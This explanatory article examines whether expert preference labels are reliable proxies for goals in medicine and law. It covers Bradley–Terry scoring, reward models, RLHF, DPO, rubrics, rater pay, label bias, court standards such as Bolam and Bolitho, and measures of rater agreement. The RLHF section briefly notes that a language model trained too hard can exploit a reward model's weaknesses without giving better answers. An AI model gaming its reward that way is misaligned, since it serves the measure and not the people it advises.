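# Reliability of expert preference labels as proxies for objectives in medicine and law

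## How an expert's choice between two answers becomes a training signal

An expert preference label is a recorded judgement by a doctor, lawyer or other specialist that one answer to a question is better than another. Companies that build AI systems for medicine and law collect many of these labels to train language models (programs that write text by predicting which words are likely to come next) and to rank finished models. The companies' ultimate objective, such as a patient's health or correct legal advice, is hard to measure. A patient may take months to recover, and a badly drafted contract may do no harm until somebody sues over it. Developers therefore use the labels as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the objective.

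Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also calls preference data a "proxy signal", because nobody can write a formula for what people want from a model. Lambert adds that asking people to compare answers is practical because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

### From one choice to a score

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. Answer A warns that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding, and suggests paracetamol. Answer B says a few days of ibuprofen with food should be fine. A doctor reads both and picks A. The stored label consists of the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one.

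Labelling projects often ask raters to do more than pick an answer. Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, tells its raters to read the conversation, assess two models' answers, decide which is better and justify the choice, according to La Nación's *Cómo es trabajar de entrenar y evaluar a una IA*. A Spanish mathematician who works there told the newspaper that raters first mark each answer on criteria such as accuracy, tone and formatting, and then choose the better one. Other projects use a graded scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers commonly reduce it to a plain A or B before training. Lambert cautions that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown and may still be wrong. For example, the doctor could have preferred one answer even if both had recommended ibuprofen.

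Ten doctors who see the same pair may split, say seven for A and three for B. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952, turns such splits into scores. It gives each answer a hidden score r and assumes that the chance of A winning depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

A 70% win rate corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. A gap of zero means an even split, and a 90% win rate needs a gap of about 2.2. Adding five points to both scores leaves the gap, and therefore the win rate, unchanged. Pairwise votes can determine only the differences between scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book. A high score therefore means that an answer is better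 than the others on offer, but no fixed point on the scale marks an answer as good.

The basic formula also treats raters as interchangeable. Liu and colleagues describe a common extension that multiplies the gap by a separate number, β, for each rater, so that raters with a higher β follow the scores more closely. With the same gap of 0.85, a rater with a β of 2 picks A about 84% of the time, and a rater with a β of 0.5 picks A about 60%.

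### From scores to a trained model

Doctors cannot read every answer a model might write, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer raters would prefer. They usually start from an existing language model and replace its last layer, which picks words, with one that outputs a single number. For each labelled pair, the reward model scores both answers, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between the scores into a predicted chance that the doctor chose A. Training then adjusts the model to make the doctor's actual choice more probable. If the doctor chose A and its score is only 0.2 higher than B's, the predicted chance is 55% and the adjustment is fairly large; if its score is 0.85 higher, the adjustment is smaller. After training on many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score answers that no doctor has read. *QuarkMed Medical Foundation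 Model Technical Report* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model in use at Alibaba, whose medical model serves millions of people. The team fitted it with the Bradley–Terry formula, partly on pairs that people had labelled by hand.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the procedure that uses those scores to change the language model itself. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the whole pipeline into four steps: people rank answers, developers combine the rankings where several people judged the same answer, they fit a reward model, and they train the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In the last step the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers slightly more likely next time. Developers do not simply maximise the score. They maximise

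average reward − τ × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance measures how far the model's probabilities have moved since training began, and τ sets the price of moving. Liu and colleagues give the reason for the penalty: a reward model is imperfect, and a language model that drifts too far can exploit its weak spots without giving better answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does away with the separate reward model. It relies on some algebra. The model that best meets the RLHF goal above gives each answer its old probability multiplied by exp(r/τ), and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for r gives the reward in terms of the old and new probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the question. The extra term cancels when the two answers respond to the same question, which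 leaves

r(A) − r(B) = τ × [log(new P(A) / old P(A)) − log(new P(B) / old P(B))]

Developers can put this into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on the doctors' choices. With τ at 1, a gap of 0.85 means that the odds of the model writing A rather than B have grown 2.33 times; a smaller τ means a larger shift. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, but it keeps the assumption that a single score per answer explains the votes. *MedLLM* (2026) reports a small test of DPO on a medical model with only about 100 million parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). DPO sharply widened the gap in probability between correct and incorrect answers, but accuracy changed little. At that size, preference training seems to have sharpened distinctions the model could already draw, without adding medical knowledge.

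The same kind of vote can rank models on a leaderboard. For *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a website where only clinicians can vote. A clinician enters a question, two randomly selected models answer it, and the clinician picks A, B, a tie or neither. The researchers then fit the Bradley–Terry formula with one score per model instead of one per answer, and resample the votes many times to estimate how much each score might vary by chance. By 1 November 2025 they had 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians on twelve models, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in first place on 1,110 points. Leaderboards commonly scale scores so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, which makes the gap of 0.85 about 147 points.

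### Rubrics

The main alternative to choosing between answers is the rubric, a list of criteria that a grader uses to score a single answer. A doctor might write four criteria for the warfarin question: the answer warns about bleeding (10 points), suggests paracetamol (5), lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care (5), and tells the patient that ibuprofen is fine (minus 8).

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, uses points this way. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the score as the sum of the points for every criterion that applies, including negative points, divided by the total positive points available. Answer A, which warns about bleeding and suggests paracetamol, would score 15 out of 20, or 75%. An answer that did both but also allowed ibuprofen would score 7 out of 20, or 35%.

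Such scores can train a model as well as test one. In one version of the method in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the reward is a weighted sum in which an "essential" criterion counts 1.0, an "important" one 0.7, an "optional" one 0.3 and a "pitfall" 0.9. A language model usually checks answers against the criteria, so experts write or correct criteria instead of choosing between answers. For *ClinAlign* (2026), physicians selected, revised and extended rubrics drafted by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which produced 7,034 training examples. The developers then drew general principles from these and used them to add another 16,872. A rubric records the expert's reasons, so a colleague can dispute them. It is still expert opinion, though, including the decision to deduct 8 points rather than 20 for the bad advice on ibuprofen.

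### Who the raters are

Many specialists get this work through an intermediary. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reported that Mercor, a San Francisco start-up, places tens of thousands of experts in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. One of them, a hospital paediatrician, spends ten hours a week on the work. Alice Chiao, an emergency doctor who also contracts through Mercor, told CNN that she tests models with cases from her practice, asks questions both as a patient would and as a doctor would, and steps in when an answer looks misleading or alarmist. Gold's *This doctor is training AI to do her job* reports that Mercor's experts consult others in their field, write a rubric and grade answers against it, and that the grades are then used in training. CBS News interviewed a Florida lawyer who does comparable work through a rival firm, Handshake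 AI, for *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*.

Advertised pay varies widely. Outlier offers doctors in the United States up to $180 an hour and Tagalog speakers in the Philippines up to $7.50, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that Mercor advertised $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. CBS News found a psychiatry listing at up to $350, and PYMNTS, summarising a Bloomberg report, gave $400 for a civil rights attorney. These figures are recruiters' offers, and often maximums. Individuals report more modest pay. Dagens PS cites an Italian lawyer whose assignments start at about $80 an hour and a doctor whose hourly rate matches a medical salary.

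It is unclear how much of the labelling is done by experts. In Báo Mới's *Doanh nghiệp AI chi tiền mua chất xám của bác sĩ*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli says that highly paid experts take part in only a small share of projects and that ordinary workers in insecure conditions still do most data work. A study his research group helped run followed 35 European workers on Outlier. They earned €1,214 a month on average, as La Nación reported, and more than half were under 30.

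The work can also be rushed. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications specialist whose client cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for any that ran over. Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software, and a spokeswoman said in Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* that the company had caught some of them using AI to critique the AI.

### Two kinds of error, and the argument for trusting the labels

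Any measurement can contain two kinds of error, noise and bias. Noise varies from one measurement to the next. For example, a patient's systolic blood pressure (the upper number) might read 138, then 146, then 141 within a few minutes, and a nurse can reduce the noise by averaging the readings. Bias, or systematic error, is consistently in one direction, so averaging doesn't remove it. If the cuff is too small for the patient's arm and every reading comes out about 10 points too high, the average of a hundred readings will be very steady but still about 10 points too high.

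Preference labels can contain both random errors and shared biases. If one doctor clicks the wrong button, the votes of other doctors will dilute the error. But if doctors as a group prefer the longer of two answers regardless of its content, collecting more votes only makes the estimate of that bias more precise, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts it into higher scores for long answers.

Coyne observes that technical reports often leave the reasons for their labelling choices partial or unstated. Written out, the argument for trusting expert preference labels as a stand-in for the objective needs five premises:

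1. There is an objective of which expert opinion is evidence. In the warfarin case, some answers are safer for the patient than others, and a doctor's view helps to tell which.
2. Experts can judge that objective with the time and information they are given. The doctor can tell which answer is safer from the text on the screen, in the minutes the task allows.
3. Their choice reports that judgement and not something else. The doctor picks A because it is safer, and not for its length, its tone or its tidy layout.
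4. The remaining errors cancel when votes are pooled. Some doctors err towards A and others towards B, so that the total comes out right.
5. A system trained to win the votes also serves the objective. As the model learns to write answers that doctors prefer, its patients become safer too.

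## What the label is supposed to stand for

Premise 1 is that there is an objective and expert opinion is evidence of it. Whether that is true depends on the kind of objective, which may be a fact anyone can check, a later outcome, or a professional standard. The warfarin question involves all three. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding, which is a fact that a drug reference will confirm. Whether this patient later bleeds is an outcome, which nobody knows when the doctor picks an answer. Whether a competent doctor would be content to give the advice is a question of professional standards. A legal memo involves the same three kinds of objective: the cases it cites exist or they don't, the client later wins or loses, and the advice was sound or unsound when the lawyer gave it.

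*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) sorts legal tasks in a similar way. Assigning a request for advice to an area of law usually has a clear correct answer, but a court filing has no single correct version because reasonable lawyers can disagree about strategy. Even the simpler tasks can lead to disputes. In *Kaiser Aluminum Warrick v US Magnesium*, the two companies disagreed over how much text one side could redact in the documents it handed over, and the court ordered it to restore the relevant parts.

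A developer hardly needs a preference label when a fact settles the matter, since they can look up the dose or the citation. Labels matter most for objectives that can't be checked this way, and there the main worry is validity, meaning how far a judgement tracks the objective it is meant to measure. Validity is different from reliability, which is how far repeated or independent judgements of the same item agree. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of the bar exam, which is supposed to measure whether a lawyer is ready to serve clients but gives too much weight to knowledge of the law and too little to practical skills. The exam could rank candidates almost identically every year and still be a poor guide to who will serve clients well. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a set of legal tasks on which practising lawyers judged AI-written work, similarly warns that raters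 may agree only because they respond to the same surface features.

### Why outcomes are hard to use

A patient's survival matters more than any doctor's opinion of the advice, but it is hard to test labels against outcomes because outcomes arrive late and we see only the one that followed the treatment the patient received. If a patient takes a drug and recovers, nobody sees what would have happened without it.

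Expert witnesses in a Scottish lawsuit disagreed about whether clinical experience showed that a treatment worked. Neil McCulloch died in April 2012, aged 39, the day after a hospital discharged him. He had fluid around his heart, possibly from an inflammation called pericarditis, and his family argued that a cardiologist should have offered him an anti-inflammatory drug such as ibuprofen. Hamblen and Burrows (2023) summarise the experts' evidence to the trial judge in the UK Supreme Court's judgment, *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board*. One expert relied on clinical experience that patients who take these drugs usually get better, and another replied that patients often get better on their own. Both statements could be true of the same patients, and no clinical trial had shown that the drugs change the course of the fluid build-up.

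A randomised trial can estimate a drug's effect on a group by comparing similar patients with and without it, but developers cannot run a trial for every answer a chatbot gives. Hospitals also record some outcomes only for patients a doctor decided to test or treat, a problem statisticians call selective labels.

In law, much besides the lawyer's work decides a case. A strong brief can lose, or a weak one win, because of the facts, the law or the judge. Yang and colleagues consider asking lawyers to pick which of two briefs came from the winning side, but reject the idea. Lawyers might do well at this task by recognising the stronger case, and good judges of drafting might do badly.

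Courts separate the quality of a decision from its result. In *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*, a negligence case from the 1980s, Lord Scarman held that a patient could not win merely by showing that an operation turned out to be unnecessary. The test was whether the decision to operate was reasonable at the time.

### Health-care cost as a stand-in for illness

Because outcomes are hard to record, developers often train on something easier. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm together with the label it was trained on, which researchers rarely get to do. American health systems used the algorithm to choose patients for a programme that gives people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people a year. The algorithm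 used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not the patient's race, to predict total medical costs for the next. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if their predicted cost was at or above the 97th percentile, and asked family doctors to consider the programme for patients above the 55th.

The researchers followed 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm was fair when judged by its own label, cost. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. The researchers then compared the scores with patients' health, measured by the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

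The gap arose because cost depends on the care people receive as well as the care they need. Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. They simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. In this simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

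They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. The table shows results for the 3% of patients each model ranked as highest risk.

| What the model learned to predict | Share of all patients' costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
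| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels would have been easy to defend. The models performed fairly similarly overall, but the share of Black patients in the top group almost doubled between the first label and the last. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost then reduced the bias by 84%.

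Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, so they could have corrected the scores, but they corrected little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. That share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of risk scores, at its actual enrolment rates, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health within each band.

Preference labels have the same limitation, even though they record expert opinion rather than cost. Developers commonly test a reward model by how well it predicts votes held out of training. A good result shows that the model has learned to predict how doctors vote, just as the cost algorithm had learned to predict what patients cost. Only a comparison with a measure outside the label, such as the count of chronic conditions in the cost example, can show whether the votes track patients' health.

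### The radiologist's grade and the patient's pain

Ziad Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan also worked with Emma Pierson and others on a 2021 study in which the weak measure came from experts. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 using X-rays. The scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, dates from research on white British patients in the 1950s. Patients with higher grades are more likely to get surgery.

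Pierson's team used X-rays and pain questionnaires from 4,172 Americans who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. On a pain scale from 0 to 100, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients. Among patients whose X-rays got the same grade from radiologists, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for only 9% of the original gap. A doctor who trusted the grade would conclude that most of the extra pain came from outside the knee, for example from stress.

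The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the patient's own pain score from the X-ray. They used 2,877 patients for training and development and tested it on the other 1,295. Adjusting for the network's prediction instead of the grade cut the racial gap from 10.6 points to 6.1, a reduction of 43%. Some of the unexplained pain therefore had a visible cause in the knee that the standard grade missed. The network's prediction also accounted for more of the gaps by income (32% against 16%) and by education (30% against 8%) than the grade did.

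The network's only input was the X-ray, so it could learn only the part of a patient's reported pain that leaves some trace in the image. This reduces the concern that stress and low mood make patients' reports too subjective to train on. The network could still have inferred a patient's race from the X-ray and predicted more pain for Black patients, but the team found that it predicted pain better than the grade did even within racial and income groups. The mix of training patients also mattered. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, while networks trained on mixed groups of the same size averaged 4.9 times.

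The new measure could change who gets treated. If surgery were considered for knees with both severe pain and a severe grade, 11% of Black patients' knees would qualify. Replacing the grade with the network's score would raise that to 22%. Pierson's team did not test whether the extra patients would benefit from an operation, and could not identify what the network was detecting in the images. The network's score explains only 16% of the variance in pain between patients, and the grade explains 10%.

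Premise 1 holds in this case, but only in a weak form. The radiologists' grades were evidence about the knee, but poorer evidence than the patients' own reports, and they left out more for some patients than for others. Adding radiologists who used the same scale would probably not have helped, because the scale seems to miss part of what hurts. Patients' reports worked well here because the purpose of treatment was to relieve their pain. Patients are not better judges in general. Someone taking warfarin, for example, cannot feel the added risk of bleeding, but a doctor knows about it.

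### When expert opinion is the standard

Illness and pain exist whatever doctors think of them, but the soundness of a contract clause may depend on what lawyers think of it. If "sound" just means what competent lawyers would accept, a lawyer's opinion is part of the standard as well as evidence of it, and much of the worry about using that opinion as a proxy disappears. Yang and colleagues come close to this view when they write that rubric scoring and pairwise choice each define quality, with no independent truth to decide between them.

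English negligence law has used a standard of this sort since 1957. A patient named Bolam suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which uses an electric current to cause a seizure. The staff had not restrained him or warned him of the danger. The expert witnesses disagreed, according to *A responsible body of medical men*, by the medical defence organisation MDDUS. One psychiatrist called the lack of restraint "foolhardy" and said he always warned his own patients. Others thought warnings unnecessary, and one feared that full details might drive a patient away. Many doctors also believed that restraint could make a fracture more likely, according to MDDUS's *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus*. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he has followed "a practice accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men", and the jury found for the hospital.

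The Bolam test therefore does not depend on which view most experts hold. Lord Scarman made explicit in *Maynard* that a patient does not win by producing competent experts who think the decision was wrong, if equally competent experts think it was reasonable. Suppose seven doctors prefer answer A and three prefer B, and all ten would accept either. Both answers pass under Bolam, but if the doctors' preferences are used as training labels, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a score 0.85 higher than B's, and training moves the model away from B.

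Hamblen and Burrows illustrate the legal approach with a diagnosis that has ten possible treatments. The doctor, supported by a responsible body of opinion, considers four of them reasonable and must tell the patient about all four, but may leave out the other six. If a rater picks the best of four answers that each recommend one of the reasonable treatments, the other three are recorded as losing. So even where expert opinion is the standard, developers would need a method, such as a rubric, that records whether each answer is acceptable, which a choice between two answers does not.

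The courts have also declined to treat expert opinion as final. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, a case summary from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, describes how Patrick Bolitho, aged two, was in hospital with breathing difficulties in January 1984 when a nurse called a senior doctor, who did not come. The main legal question was whether a competent doctor who did attend would have put a tube into his windpipe, and the experts disagreed. The House of Lords ruled in 1997 that a court may, in rare cases, reject a body of expert opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis.

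The hospital still won because the judges were satisfied that its expert's opinion had a logical basis, even though they did not have to agree with it. According to Timms Law's *Clinical Negligence*, the hospital's expert thought that the boy's symptoms suggested only a small risk of respiratory failure, too small to justify an invasive procedure. The judges also referred to two earlier cases in which the defence had failed, one about doctors and the other about lawyers.

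Bolitho weakens the view that expert opinion is itself the standard. The expert reasoned from the chance of respiratory failure and the danger of the tube, neither of which depended on what experts thought. His opinion was valuable as evidence about those risks. Courts in negligence cases also address a narrower question than developers do. They decide whether a doctor fell below an acceptable level of care and may owe compensation. Two pieces of advice can both meet that standard even though one is worse for the patient. Expert opinion can define the range of acceptable advice if the experts can give reasons for it. Within that range, premise 1 needs some further objective, such as the patient's health or wishes.

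### When values conflict

The courts have moved furthest from Bolam on patients' wishes. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a pregnant woman with diabetes faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor did not mention it, because she expected the woman would then ask for a caesarean and thought that caesareans were not in mothers' interests. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The Supreme Court held that the doctor should have disclosed the risk, even if other responsible doctors would also have withheld it. Patients decide which of the risks identified by doctors to run, so a doctor must mention any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant. In *McCulloch* the court kept the professional test for deciding which treatments are reasonable, and Ruck Keene (2023), in *Bolam, Bolitho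 and Informed Consent*, notes that English and Scottish law agree on this.

A doctor choosing between two chatbot answers makes a medical judgement and a value judgement in a single choice. If one answer mentions a frightening but unlikely side effect and the other leaves it out, the doctor's preference partly reflects a view about what patients ought to hear, and doctors have no special authority on that question.

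Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, measured how much physicians differ when values conflict. They wrote 50 cases with the help of a language model, each offering two medically reasonable recommendations. In one case, a doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will or let them go. The researchers tagged each option as promoting, violating or neutral towards each of four values from medical ethics, which does not rank them: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice.

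Twenty-five American physicians each chose between two options in 50 cases. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.244. The researchers selected the cases for their conflicts and recruited the physicians mainly through academic medical centres, so these figures do not describe agreement in everyday medicine. But they suggest that competent doctors who read the same facts can disagree without any of them having made a mistake.

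The physicians also differed over which values were at stake. Eight physicians tagged the options again without seeing the original tags, with two or three physicians per case, and pairs of them agreed on 59% of tags. In 83% of the disagreements, one physician judged an option neutral towards a value while another judged that it promoted or violated that value. Disagreements over whether an option promoted or violated a value were much rarer. Raters could apply a rubric item such as "respects the patient's autonomy" differently because they disagree about when autonomy is involved.

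To estimate each decision-maker's priorities, Chandak and colleagues fitted the formula

log-odds of choosing option 1 = w(A)Δ(A) + w(B)Δ(B) + w(N)Δ(N) + w(J)Δ(J)

where the letters stand for the four values. Each Δ is the tag of option 1 minus the tag of option 2, counting "promotes" as 1, "neutral" as 0 and "violates" as −1. Each w measures how much weight the decision-maker gives to that value. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with an option's score built up from the values it serves. When many physicians' choices go into one fit, the weights describe a blend of them. For the 25 physicians together, autonomy received 43.7% of the total weight. For four of the twelve language models in the study, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, it received between 6% and 13%. The exact priorities are uncertain, because they depend on the disputed tags. With the physicians' new tags, only six of the twelve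 models kept the same top value.

Pooling votes hides the reason for a split. If 13 physicians choose to hold the psychiatric patient because they put safety first, and 12 choose discharge because they put the patient's freedom first, the Bradley–Terry gap between the options is 0.08. The gap would be the same if all 25 had been unsure and their guesses had split 13 to 12. More votes would reduce the effect of guessing, but they would not settle whether safety or freedom should come first. A model trained on the pooled votes would learn a slight preference for detention, which may not match any physician's reasoning.

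The language models in the study did not reproduce the split either. The researchers gave each model every case ten times, and a typical model made the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of cases. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians. Their written answers usually mentioned values on both sides before recommending one option. Every case stated what the patient, or someone speaking for the patient, wanted. The physicians had this information and disagreed about how much it should count.

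## Agreement between experts and what it leaves out

Premise 2 is that experts can judge the objective with the time and information a labelling task allows. Researchers can rarely test this directly, because they would need to know the right answers already, so they usually check whether experts agree with each other. If one doctor marks a chatbot's advice on warfarin as safe and another marks it as unsafe, either one of them is wrong or they are applying different standards. Frequent disagreement is therefore evidence against premise 2, and agreement is weaker evidence for it because experts can make the same mistake.

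### Four measures of agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can look impressive merely because one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement that chance would produce if each rater handed out verdicts at random, at their own usual rates. Suppose two doctors each mark 100 answers as safe or unsafe, and differ on ten of them, five in each direction. The table shows three ways this could happen.

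| Both say safe | Both say unsafe | They differ | Agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In the last row, the doctors agreed on 90% of the answers, but each marked five answers as unsafe and none of these overlapped.

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, asked ten physicians whether language models had answered exam-style questions correctly. Pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of the answers on average, with a kappa of 0.612. For a small model that got only 13.6% of its answers right, agreement was 89.1% and kappa was 0.618. For a larger model that was right more often, agreement was lower, at 82.9%, but kappa was higher, at 0.656.

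Kappa can be hard to interpret when almost every item deserves the same verdict. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two physicians rated how reasonable an AI's tags for health queries were. They gave identical scores 83–87% of the time, but kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18 because nearly all the scores were at the top of the scale. This can also happen with preference votes. When three physicians compared simulated patients for *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), they mostly preferred the same simulator, and Fleiss' kappa was −0.06 despite substantial raw agreement. A low kappa in such cases may mean only that the raters had few chances to show they could tell good from bad.

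Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters and missing ratings, and it can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It uses the same scale as kappa, and both are negative when raters disagree more than chance would predict. The German physicians also rated each question as easy, medium or hard. Philipp's team squared the distance between ratings, so a disagreement between easy and hard counted four times as much as one between easy and medium. Alpha was 0.208 for difficulty and 0.598 for correctness.

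For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items instead of differences between raters or inconsistency. Averaging several raters increases it. If one rater's score has an ICC of R, the average of k raters has an ICC of

kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

*SoK: Grading Open-Text Legal Answers* (Nagl, 2026) describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.58 for a single professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17.

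Papers may report the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater or for the average of several raters, so readers need to check which one is given. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), four physicians rated AI-written health summaries. Their average rating had an ICC of 0.653 for relevance but only 0.416 for harm. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the ICC for a single physician's rating of harm would be about 0.15.

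### Why agreement does not prove validity

All four measures compare raters with each other, not with the objective, so they show reliability but not validity. A shared mistake can raise the ICC. If every grader gives extra marks for length, long essays will consistently score higher than short ones, which the ICC formula includes in the differences between essays. Studies in Nagl's survey found that law-exam grades rise with answer length, legible handwriting and legal jargon. Longer answers may well cover more law, but neat handwriting has nothing to do with legal skill.

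Low reliability limits validity. If raters' errors are random, the correlation between their scores and the objective cannot exceed the square root of the reliability. One law professor's scores have a reliability of 0.58, which limits the correlation to √0.58, or about 0.76. For the average of 17 professors' scores, the limit is 0.98. The actual correlations could be anywhere below these limits.

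Experts also tend to agree more about some qualities than others, and the ones they agree on most are not always the most important. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians scored an AI tool that advises patients on emergencies, rating 13 qualities from 1 to 6. They gave the same score for medical jargon 90% of the time, for the accuracy of the advice on urgency 37.5% of the time, and for the accuracy of the diagnosis 25% of the time. Across all the qualities, they matched exactly on 48.7% of scores and came within one point on 88.8%. The figure for jargon may be high partly because most answers deserved the same score. Still, a developer who kept only the ratings with high exact agreement would lose the ratings of diagnostic accuracy while keeping those of jargon.

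### What drives disagreement between physicians

The largest body of evidence on physicians comes from HealthBench, for which physicians wrote criteria and checked whether chatbot answers met them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that two physicians agreed 55% to 75% of the time, and that physicians agreed with OpenAI's automatic grader at about the same rate. The physicians judged single answers rather than choosing between two, but both tasks require much the same skill.

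Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases. In each case, physicians marked whether one answer met one criterion. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of all verdicts were "met", two physicians who guessed at that rate would disagree on only about 35% of cases. Those two disagreement rates imply a kappa of roughly 0.36.

The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts and the identity of the criterion for 15.8%, leaving 81.8% unexplained. Strict or lenient physicians were therefore not the main source of disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

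The statistical model had no term for the case itself, so the remaining 81.8% includes real differences between answers that met a criterion and answers that did not, and should not be read as the share of verdicts in dispute. It also includes physicians' different reactions to the same case and any inconsistency within one physician's judgements.

A separate analysis examined only whether physicians split on a case. The criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variation, depending on the method. None of the 300 pairs of medical specialties differed significantly. The researchers also tried to predict splits, and did only slightly better than chance using features such as answer length and no better than chance using the full text. Physicians split more often on borderline answers than on clearly good ones, partly because an answer that everyone passes is by definition not a split.

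Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the questions by type of uncertainty. "Reducible" uncertainty meant that the question was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, and "irreducible" uncertainty meant that medicine has no clear answer. The table covers 8,526 cases.

| Kind of uncertainty | Cases on which physicians split | Odds of a split, relative to no uncertainty |
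|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Irreducible only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Reducible | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Physicians seem to have disagreed because they made different assumptions about facts missing from the questions. If the warfarin question does not mention the patient's age or kidney function, one doctor may picture a healthy 50-year-old and another a frail 85-year-old. A developer can fix this by supplying the facts or by letting raters say what they would need to know.

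The result for irreducible uncertainty is more surprising. It may arise because physicians can agree on how to talk about a question that nobody can answer. Of HealthBench's seven groups of criteria, those about expressing uncertainty had the lowest rate of disagreement (19.2%) and those about asking for more context had the highest (30.0%). The finding doesn't contradict the disputes over patients' values that Chandak and colleagues recorded, because a gap in medical knowledge is different from a conflict between safety and freedom.

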